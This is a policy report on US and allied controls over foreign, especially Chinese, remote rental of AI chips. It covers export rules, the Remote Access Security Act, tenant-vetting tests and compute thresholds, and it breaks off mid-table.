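# Tenant vetting, mandatory logging and cross-border audits as controls on foreign access to AI computing power

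## How AI chips are rented across borders

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips, mainly those of the American company Nvidia, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China. A company in China can still use such chips by renting them in a data centre in another country and working on them over a network, which is known in export control as remote access. Until November 2026, US law did almost nothing to regulate this. The main tools for controlling it are checks on who the customer is, records of what the customer does, and inspections of the data centres.

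Renting is the normal way to get AI compute, for American developers as well as Chinese ones. Virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. All of them except Meta rent part of it out.

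### The parties to a rental

Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants ten thousand Nvidia chips to train its next model. A company outside China, say in Singapore, first buys servers containing the chips from a server maker. It then houses them in a building with a great deal of power and cooling, which it may run itself or share with other companies as a customer of the building's operator, perhaps in Malaysia. A provider sells time on the chips. The provider is often also the owner, but it can be a company that owns neither the chips nor the building. The developer, as the tenant, logs in, uploads code and data, runs the training job and downloads the finished model, while the chips stay outside China. One real chain of this kind runs from the server maker Aivres through the provider Aolani Cloud to a site in Malaysia, with TikTok's parent ByteDance as tenant, according to w.media's *ByteDance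 deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026).

Four roles, then, and the law that applies is different for each.

| Role | What it involves | Whose law reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Buys the servers and holds title to them | The owner's home country; also the United States, whose export rules follow the chips when they move or change hands |
| Building operator | Supplies space, power and cooling | The host country, where the data centre stands |
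| Seller of chip time | Signs the contract, opens the account, sends the bill | The seller's home country; also the United States if Americans take part in the sale |
| Tenant | Logs in and runs the work | The tenant's home country; the United States mostly through the other three |

In 2023 CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined which rentals US export law could cover. The main legal basis for control was the category of "US persons", which includes citizens anywhere in the world, permanent residents, US companies and anyone located in the United States. The category does not include a separately established foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company, but it does include the subsidiary's American managers and employees. Two identical server halls in Malaysia could therefore be treated differently depending on whether their sales teams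 include US persons, and CSET warned that foreign providers might respond by taking Americans off their China sales.

CSET thought that Chinese-owned providers would remain subject to Chinese law even when their data centres are abroad. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever it is stored. A single rental can therefore subject one company to orders from two governments.

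### What the tenant gets

Rentals also differ in how much of the machine the tenant controls. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the standard terms. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider supplies processing, storage and networks, and the tenant installs whatever software it likes, including the operating system. In platform as a service (PaaS), the tenant brings or writes applications built with tools the provider supports, and the provider manages the operating system. In software as a service (SaaS), the tenant uses the provider's finished application, such as web-based email.

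These labels matter once they enter a law, because a developer can train the same model on bare machines or on a managed platform. A control that names only IaaS misses the managed platforms. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) makes this criticism in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill that would give the US government clear power over remote access.

Under the NIST definition, a cloud customer can also order computing power automatically, without dealing with anyone at the provider, and generally does not know exactly where the machines are. Both features make it easy for a tenant to stay anonymous and for work to cross borders unnoticed. But cloud systems also meter each customer's use, typically because customers pay by use, so a record of consumption already exists. The largest rentals are long-term contracts that customers cannot sign through anonymous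 self-service. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's upcoming capacity in contracts of five to seven years.

Colocation falls outside the three service models. The facility leases out floor space, power and cooling, while the servers belong to the customer or a third party. The building's operator may have no login on the machines and not know what they are doing. Resellers can also make it hard to identify users, because they rent compute from a provider and rent it out to others. Unless a reseller passes along its customers' names, the provider's records list only the reseller.

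Mell and Grance define a hybrid cloud as two or more distinct cloud infrastructures that "remain unique entities" but are joined by technology that lets data and applications move between them. Their example is "cloud bursting", in which one cloud takes on work that exceeds another's capacity. Microsoft's *An Inconvenient Truth of the NIST Definition of Cloud Computing, SP 800-145* argues that the term is ambiguous and often misused, partly because NIST classifies private and public clouds by their intended users but hybrid clouds by how they are joined.

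For export control, the technical connection between machines matters less than who owns them and where they are. A bank that links its own servers to a public cloud in the same city, under the same law, has a hybrid cloud by NIST's definition but raises no export-control concern. For policy, it is more useful to define a hybrid cloud loosely, as an arrangement that combines a customer's own machines with rented ones, often in several countries and under several owners. For example, a developer might prepare data on its own chips in Shanghai, train on rented ones in Malaysia and serve the finished model from a third country through a reseller. If its engineers just copy files from one place to the next, NIST's definition may not apply, but a regulator would still face several owners and several legal systems, and no single company would see the whole job.

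### Why export controls miss renting

Export rules can require a licence when a chip leaves the US, moves from one foreign country to another, or changes hands within a foreign country. Renting access to a chip involves none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has also long held that providing cloud computing is a service, which its regulations don't cover.

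King (2026) points out in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that, as of May 2026, Nvidia could not sell its Blackwell chips to Chinese customers, and licences for the older H200 reportedly stopped at 75,000 chips per customer. There was no cap on renting either chip. BIS tightened the rules on buying that year with guidance that stops Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad from purchasing advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*. The guidance dealt with ownership, so a non-Chinese company in a permitted country could still buy the chips and sell access to them. TechSpot reported that a data centre executive in Singapore called this arrangement "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

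Renting out AI chips should be easier to control than selling them, as Heim and Egan (2023) argued to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. Once a chip is abroad, the exporting government knows little about who uses it next, cannot see what it is used for, and cannot switch it off. A cloud provider can check a customer's identity, see how much compute the customer uses, and cut off access at any moment, but it will do so only if it wants to or has to. Heim and Egan had mainly American companies in mind. A provider in Malaysia that depends on one very large Chinese tenant has the same ability to cut off access but far less reason to use it.

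Tan separates two gaps in the law, and they need different repairs.

Chips in third countries left the United States under its export rules, so BIS could have attached conditions to their use when it licensed the export, but for years it chose not to. An interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

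The second gap concerns chips inside the United States. Selling a chip to a company that operates in the country is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. CSET gave the example of an Alibaba Cloud data centre in Virginia. Export controls would not stop it from buying the most advanced chips, because the chips would not be going to China. The new rule probably leaves this gap open. BIS (2026) presented it as a measure against remote computing arrangements "involving data centers in third countries", and a control based on exports is hard to apply where no export took place.

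Tan finds solid proof that Chinese firms rent AI chips in third countries, but very little information about renting inside the United States. He suspects that Chinese firms prefer to avoid American soil because the US government can collect intelligence there more easily. That preference may change if they can no longer rent elsewhere. Tan argues for closing both gaps together, since a rule on foreign data centres alone would encourage Chinese firms to look at American ones.

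### How much compute Chinese firms rent

Nobody outside the providers knows the extent of cross-border AI chip rental. In August 2026, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). BIS gave no figure when it announced its remote access rule in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026).

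The available figures are outside estimates, measured in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its theoretical number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion. The measure is rough because it leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. IAPS cites an estimate that Chinese firms rent about 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60 percent.

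The 670,000 figure is the low end of a very wide range in King's article in the newsletter The Substrate. To get the high end, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that rent nothing out left about 16 million, and subtracting what the leading American AI developers use left about 11 million. After sorting Nvidia's remaining customers further, King arrived at about 9 million available for anyone to rent. That is a ceiling on supply and doesn't show who the tenants are. King based the low end on what journalists and companies have disclosed about Chinese rentals. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the low end if the reports are accurate, but this is a guess that assumes few rentals have gone unreported.

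The 60 percent figure is even less certain, because it also depends on how much compute China has without renting. It implies a base of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates about 1.8 million by adding up legal purchases, smuggled chips and domestic production. On that base, the same 670,000 would add only about 37 percent.

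ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented part is higher, with a median of about 1.03 million and a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its analyst assigned a range of possible sizes to each known or reported cluster, added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from those ranges. The piece calls this part of the count "the mother of all uncertainties". Like King's estimate, it relies on deals that happened to come to light. A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, worked backwards from the AI workloads China runs and reached the same overall total of 2.8 million, including rented chips. The match offers limited reassurance because the demand-side estimate assumes that a fifth of all China's chips are busy at any moment. If the share were a tenth, the total would double.

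The most recent estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It put rented compute at about 24 percent of China's total and smuggled chips at about 22 percent, as 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, reported for the Korean news site iNews24. On the trends before the November rule, the rented part would have grown from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. (The smuggled total is easy to confuse with the rented one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, almost the same number as King's for something else entirely.)

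So a figure somewhere around a million is reasonable for 2026, and anyone who offers a second digit is guessing.

Chinese firms seem able to use rented foreign chips for large-scale training. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest large language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that such training is practical because of the network delay between China and the data centre, but a training job runs inside the data centre, and the tenant only has to send in code and data and fetch the result. China's own restrictions on sending data abroad look like a more serious obstacle than the delay.

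Much of this guesswork concerns facts that the providers have on file. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say. In spring 2026 the cloud companies had no binding duty even to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Under tenant vetting, also called know-your-customer or KYC, the provider would establish a customer's identity, ultimate owner and stated purpose before opening an account. Logging records what the tenant does with the chips, at a minimum how many it uses and for how long, which providers already measure for billing. In an audit, someone from outside examines the data centre and its records to check whether the provider has accurately recorded who its tenants are and how they use the chips.

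## The legal basis for controlling rented compute

A government needs a law that covers compute rental before it can require anyone to check tenants, keep logs or open a data centre to inspectors. Export control law was written for items sent abroad and does not clearly cover rental. The US government has four options. It can attach conditions to chip export licences or restrict what buyers abroad may use the chips for, but neither covers data centres in the United States. To cover those as well, it can ask Congress for power over remote access or use emergency powers over American cloud companies.

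### Why renting out a computer is not an export

In October 2008, BIS received a letter asking whether cloud computing fell under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it administers. BIS (2009) replied that selling computing capacity did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

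According to the reply, a provider is not the exporter when a customer abroad creates sensitive data on rented machines and downloads it, because the customer gets the main benefit. Under the EAR an exporter has to be a person in the United States, so the customer is not the exporter either, and the export in this case has no exporter.

BIS made some exceptions. A provider that sends a customer non-public software or manuals may well be exporting them. Americans need a licence for services that they know will directly help certain missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, even if the EAR do not otherwise cover those services. If BIS allowed a computer to be exported on condition that certain foreigners not use it, that condition still applies after the owner connects the computer to a cloud. BIS waived this condition for clouds that spread work over so many machines that nobody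 can tell who is using which. The waiver suits the shared clouds of 2009 better than one where a single tenant has reserved a whole hall of Nvidia servers for five years.

Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States normally counts as a "deemed export" and can require a licence. In 2011 BIS further concluded that cloud providers did not need such licences for foreign staff who maintain their systems because, as Latham & Watkins explain, the provider is not the exporter of technology that its users access or download. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) was unimpressed by the reasoning and described the opinion as another battle between BIS and cloud computing with "no clear victor".

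The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned online stores where customers run software on the seller's server without downloading it. Foreign customers send in data and get processed data back, so no software leaves the country. Under the opinion, even foreign governments could use certain restricted encryption software this way without a licence.

The wording of the EAR supports BIS's position. Hamamoto (2026), in *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count*, an article for a Japanese company that sells export-compliance software, explains that, except in a special case for spacecraft, an "export" requires either that something leaves the United States or that someone discloses technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. Running a calculation on a chip for a customer in Shenzhen does neither. In 2023 a commenter asked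 BIS how the old opinions fitted with its new controls on AI chips. BIS answered that it was "also concerned" about China's use of rented infrastructure and was still considering what to do, but it left the opinions in place.

### Conditions on export licences

When a chip needs an export licence, BIS can attach conditions to the licence, including conditions on who uses the chip remotely. This requires no new law, and the applicant has to agree before the chip ships, when BIS has the most leverage. BIS can also set stricter conditions for riskier destinations.

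BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences for certain chips going to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review and attached conditions to approval. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), exporters must require the final recipients to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised parties from accessing the chips remotely. Hamamoto adds that applicants must list the intended remote users in specified countries.

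Licence conditions are a weak control because they apply only where a licence is required. Until November 2026 a non-Chinese company could generally buy advanced chips for a site in Malaysia without one. Chips in Malaysia that served Chinese customers therefore often carried no screening duty, even though chips that BIS approved for China did. The November 2026 rule requires licences for Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts most American-owned buyers. BIS cannot use licence conditions to control data centres inside the United States, because a domestic sale needs no export licence.

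In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced its AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide for advanced chips. The rule also covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). With that rule in force, BIS could have set licence conditions on remote access to a large share of the world's new AI data centres.

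In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for the next eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which parts were still in force. BIS formally rescinded it, along with the control on model weights, in its November 2026 rule.

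### Controls on what the chips are used for

An end-use control requires a licence because of what someone will do with an item, wherever it is going. BIS chose this type of control in November 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports advanced chips, moves them between foreign countries or transfers them within one needs a licence if they know that the data centre receiving them will supply significant compute to companies from China or another embargoed country.

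This reaches further than licence conditions. It applies even to a Malaysian provider with no American staff, owners or customers, because the provider still needs American chips. BIS could also adopt it without Congress, and it took effect on publication.

The rule covers data centres "wherever located", but shipping servers within the United States is not an export, so American sites probably remain outside it.

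BIS's authority to control rented compute is open to question because it told cloud companies for years that its rules didn't cover their service. Providers had built their compliance programmes around the 2009 opinion. Many in Congress seem to have assumed that BIS lacked this authority, and the House passed a bill in January 2026 to give it authority over remote access.

The reply is that the rule controls the chips, not the service. Selling compute still isn't an export, but sending a chip to Malaysia is, and BIS may ask what the chip is for. The 2009 opinion supports BIS here, since it says that restrictions on an exported computer survive "even if the computer or software will be used to provide a service". The three opinions also interpreted the regulations of the time, which BIS can amend, and they predate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS now relies. The law firm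 Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

That reply works well for chips that have not shipped yet, but less well when a data centre that has owned its chips for two years signs a new Chinese tenant, because the chips neither move nor change owner. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, and the 2018 act does define such a transfer to include a change in the item's end use or end user. But it is arguable whether a provider that was already renting out its chips changes their end use by taking a new tenant. The penalty BIS threatens suggests some caution. Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", so the stated penalty affects the next chips they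 buy, not the service they already sell.

A court may not settle this soon. The 2018 act exempts BIS's export-control work from the ordinary procedure for challenging agency rules, so a provider would have to bring an unusual claim, such as that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. A provider that expects to buy more Nvidia chips also has good reason not to sue the agency that licenses them.

### Rentals that began before the rule

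BIS's November rule also contains what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave China-based companies remote access. If those data centres were already unlawful, their owners may face penalties for chips they bought years ago.

A licence requirement from November 2023 covers advanced chips sent anywhere in the world if they are "destined to or for" a company that is based in an arms-embargoed country or has its ultimate parent there. BIS moved this requirement to a different place in the regulations when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, so when it stopped enforcing that rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in 2026 guidance that it did, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* explains.

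The legality of a rental may depend heavily on how the word "for" is read. Suppose a provider in Malaysia buys thousands of chips because one Chinese company has already agreed to rent them all. The provider owns the chips but arguably bought them for the tenant. If so, the purchase needed a licence in 2024, just as it does now. If "for" refers only to the company that receives or owns the chips, the arrangement was lawful until November 2026.

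Most outside readers took the second view. Wiley Rein state that before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would need a licence. In October 2026 Hamamoto advised readers not to call such rentals "evasion", because they were outside the rules. BIS would find it difficult to claim that ordinary renting was always illegal, because it left the 2009 opinion standing and in 2023 treated renting as a problem that still needed a regulatory response. It has a stronger case that renting was already illegal where a data hall was built and filled to order for a single Chinese tenant.

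US rules generally forbid people to use or service an item they know was exported unlawfully, which could have forced data centres to switch off disputed chips. The 2026 guidance lets "bona fide operators" keep using and servicing these chips until further notice, but BIS did not define that term (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could avoid much of this by giving BIS the power to control remote access itself, which is the aim of the Remote Access Security Act (RASA). Representative Bill Huizenga argued for the bill in the House debate by saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

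The House passed the bill, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Nobody spoke against it on the floor, and all 22 opponents were Republicans. Gabe Amo, a Democrat who supported the bill, argued that withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule had left "no clear or consistent safeguards" against remote use of American chips.

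RASA adds "remote access" beside "export" throughout the 2018 act, in the parts on licensing, penalties and enforcement. It does not change the definition of "export", though press accounts often describe it as turning remote access into an export. The added words include the "provision" of access, so BIS could hold the provider responsible as well as the tenant. The bill would not ban any rental by itself. BIS would still have to write rules, and the Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about them but would not need their approval.

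The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, which Senator Dave McCormick introduced in December 2025. The two differ a good deal.

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| To which items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which gives technical specifications for sensitive goods |
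| Through which services | Any network connection, including the internet and cloud services | IaaS, as NIST defines it |
| Test of risk | The Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk | Risks that the bill lists, such as offensive cyber operations |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

In the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a supporter of the House bill, described it as covering people "of concern" from the four adversary countries. The text printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) has no such limit, so BIS could in principle require a licence for a university in Germany, though a future administration might never use that power.

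IAPS would keep the Senate's narrower list of items but widen its list of services. To cover training on managed platforms, it wants the bill to include platform as a service (PaaS) and to name services that let customers develop, train, fine-tune or run AI models. This seems right, because if coverage depends on which layer of software a provider installs, providers could avoid the law by installing another layer.

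It is less clear whether the House bill covers finished software. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the text covers software as a service (SaaS), and IAPS thinks it appears to. A commercial chatbot is SaaS, and its users are remotely using a model and the chips it runs on. If the bill does cover SaaS, BIS could decide which foreigners may use American AI models, which would reverse the reasoning of its 2014 opinion.

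The government has already tried to restrict access to models by other means. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls meant for military-intelligence users, and it was unclear whether "transfer" included answering questions over the internet. Anthropic shut off access to the models, presumably because it thought it did. IAPS would prefer Congress to spell out what BIS may and may not do with models, so that officials stop using powers meant for other purposes. It does not conclude that Congress should leave SaaS out.

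Both texts could apply to chips inside the United States. The Senate's version, in the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, requires only that the user be outside the country and away from the item. An engineer in Shanghai who rents a server in Virginia meets that test. The House's first version, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* of 2024, covered items "without regard to the physical location", but the House dropped those words in 2026. The change may matter little, since items in the United States are subject to the EAR anyway, but a lawyer could cite it when disputing the law's reach.

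Ownership could matter more, because the narrower Senate text could stop Alibaba from renting servers in Virginia but leave it free to buy them there. If Alibaba's engineers in China log in to servers that the company owns in Virginia, they are using a network connection, which is enough for the House text. But they may not be using a "cloud infrastructure service", which the Senate text requires. The difference could also affect Tencent, which Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* lists as having a site in San Francisco.

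RASA is unlikely to become law in this Congress. The House passed the 2024 version by voice vote, but it died in the Senate Banking Committee. Both current bills went to the same committee, and Hamamoto found no further action on either as of 4 October 2026. If they have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Emergency powers over American providers

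The president can also regulate the company that sells the compute, whatever chips it uses. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 under a 1977 law that lets presidents control foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The order told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify their foreign customers, and allowed the department to restrict certain accounts. The department proposed a customer verification rule in January 2024 but did not make it final.

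This power applies to American providers wherever their data centres are, including in the United States. It covers Amazon's customers in Virginia as well as those in Singapore, if the American company makes the sale. It does not cover the independent foreign providers that the November 2026 rule was written for, so the power and the rule would each cover much of what the other misses. Neither covers a Chinese company that buys its own servers in the United States instead of renting.

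A president can use emergency powers quickly but has to renew the emergency every year, and a successor can cancel the order. The emergency behind the 2021 order also concerns malicious cyber activity, which justifies checking whether a customer is a hacker better than it justifies keeping Alibaba from training a commercial language model. The 2024 proposal's provisions on foreign customers' AI training relied on a second order, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

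A newer bill, the Cloud Security Act, would deal with American providers by statute. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on 26 June 2026. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes it as a response to adversaries renting restricted chips through American cloud companies. The bill would help those companies flag suspicious behaviour and report misuse, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). Moolenaar specifically mentioned "backdoor access to U.S. data centers", which is the gap that BIS's rule leaves.

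### Japan and other host countries

An American rule would be easier to apply if the countries that host the chips had matching laws, but Japan has no such law. Its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires licences for exports of goods, which it defines as movable property. Hamamoto points out that a server in Osaka doesn't move when someone in another country uses it. The act also covers technology, but Japanese officials define that as specific information needed to design, make or use a product, which doesn't include processing power.

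Hamamoto admits that this is an argument from silence. BIS put its view of rented compute in writing, but he could find no equivalent statement from the Japanese government.

Japan is stricter than the United States about software, however. Under official Japanese guidance, making a controlled program usable on a server counts as providing it, even if the customer can't download anything. BIS concluded the opposite in 2014. A Japanese provider can therefore rent out bare chips freely but may need a licence if it has installed controlled software on them.

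The Japanese government does not seem in a hurry to change this. An export-control panel's interim report of April 2024 did not mention cloud computing or data centres. Another government panel discussed data centres in January 2026, but it focused on protecting the data inside them and warned against holding up investment in new ones.

Other export controls have a similar gap. The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use items (products with both civilian and military uses) covers goods that leave the EU, software and technology sent or made available abroad, and technical assistance. On its face, selling processing time does not fall into any of these categories. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country, but this requirement does not cover a chip that stays in Johor and is used remotely by a customer in Beijing.

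## Deciding which customers, services and amounts of compute are covered

A government that can control rented compute must still decide which rentals to control. Requiring a licence for every foreign customer would overwhelm the regulator with applications from universities and small companies, but if the rule named only a few Chinese firms, they could rent through subsidiaries with other names. The November 2026 rule falls between these two approaches. BIS issued it but said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it.

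Its central provision, a new section of the EAR (15 CFR 744.24), requires a licence for chips that a supplier knows are bound for a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies from embargoed countries. The provision also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can still approve a rental to a Chinese firm.

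BIS did not limit the provision to particular cloud services. Its preamble to the rule refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which fits both bare machines and managed platforms, and presumably a tenant who goes through a reseller. The wording may also fit finished services. For example, a Chinese company that buys huge volumes of output from a model hosted in Singapore does not access the chips directly, but it indirectly uses a great deal of compute. The Senate's version of RASA, which names only IaaS, would not cover that customer.

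### What the supplier has to know

In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoided finding out. So a server maker that ships 5,000 chips to a new Malaysian company without asking who will use them can't safely claim ignorance.

The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The investigation must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in those countries, which is broader than the licence test. For example, a provider must check whether a Chinese investor holds a 10 percent stake in its tenant, even though that stake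 alone would not trigger the licence requirement.

Whether a sale needs a licence under this provision depends on what the supplier knows at the time. A company in Osaka that buys 2,000 chips before signing any tenants may honestly not know who will use them, and its supplier may not know either. In that case the sale needs no licence, but the question comes up again when a tenant signs.

### Which tenants count as Chinese

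A tenant is covered if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. According to Perkins Coie, the list had 22 members in January 2025, including Russia, Iran and North Korea but also Haiti, Lebanon and Zimbabwe. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

BIS already used this test for purchases, and its guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the test applies worldwide, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company's Singapore-registered subsidiary therefore counts as a Chinese buyer. The guidance also pointed companies to the EAR's procedure for reporting their own violations. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* says this may signal tougher enforcement.

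The November rule applies the same test to renting, but the Singapore subsidiary can rent several hundred advanced chips without the licence it needs to buy even one.

A headquarters test is fairly easy to apply, since most companies have one publicly known head office, but it can cover too many companies or too few. Volvo Cars is headquartered in Gothenburg, but its majority owner is the Chinese carmaker Geely. If Volvo rented a thousand H100s in Sweden to train driver-assistance software, the ultimate-parent test would count it as a Chinese customer. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. If a start-up with no parent company made the same move only on paper and kept all its engineers in Hangzhou, it might fall outside the rule.

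A rule-maker could use ownership shares instead. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this in its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least 50 percent owned by them. The United States suspended the rule for a year in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one-year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025). BIS's suspension notice (2025) scheduled further changes to the regulations for 10 November 2026, the day after the suspension was due to end.

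An ownership test would cover some companies that a headquarters test misses, but one that required majority Chinese ownership could miss ByteDance, one of the largest known Chinese tenants, although it is run from Beijing. The company has said that international investors own about 60 percent of it and that its founders and employees own the rest. Companies can also sell shares until Chinese ownership is just below the 50 percent threshold, which is easier than moving a head office.

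Nationality is the crudest test available. A rule based on users' citizenship would cover a Chinese doctoral student at a German university but miss a Canadian engineer working for Alibaba. It would also require providers to collect passports from people they have no contract with. For a control aimed at large companies, headquarters and ultimate parent seem the best basis, with ownership as a reason to look more closely.

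### The threshold in chips

A rental is significant if it provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the EAR's measure of a chip's power. It is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For an H100, that is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which the chip reaches only when the data contain zeros in a regular pattern. The EAR use the lower, "dense" figure.)

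An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so a rental must include at least 758 of them to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough. Nvidia sells chips of this generation in racks of 72, so the fifth rack puts a rental over the threshold.

The threshold is small compared with the rentals that prompted the rule. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s in Malaysia come to about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the threshold. The low estimate of all the compute that Chinese firms rent, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is nearly 900 times the threshold. The big known deals exceed the threshold by so much that its exact level doesn't affect whether they are covered.

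The threshold looks less strict when compared with the rules on sales to China. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced for such sales in January 2026 covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Loveless, in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. The H200 qualifies, and the reported cap of 75,000 chips per customer adds up to about 100 times the TPP at which a rental abroad needs a licence.

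The two sets of limits also measure different things. The January limits apply to each chip and take account of memory, which often determines how fast a chip can run a finished model. The rental threshold covers only the chips' combined arithmetic speed. A tenant just below 12,000,000 TPP therefore has an incentive to choose chips with faster memory.

### What a tenant can train below the threshold

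TPP can be converted into training runs with a few assumptions. Suppose the tenant trains in 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice, and gets 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Over 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second

750,000 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

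The table shows how long a rental exactly at the threshold would take to reach the amount of compute used in some known training runs, and to reach two cutoffs that lawmakers have used. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10^26, as did the AI Diffusion Rule for its control on model weights.

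| Training run or legal mark | Operations | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 12 days |
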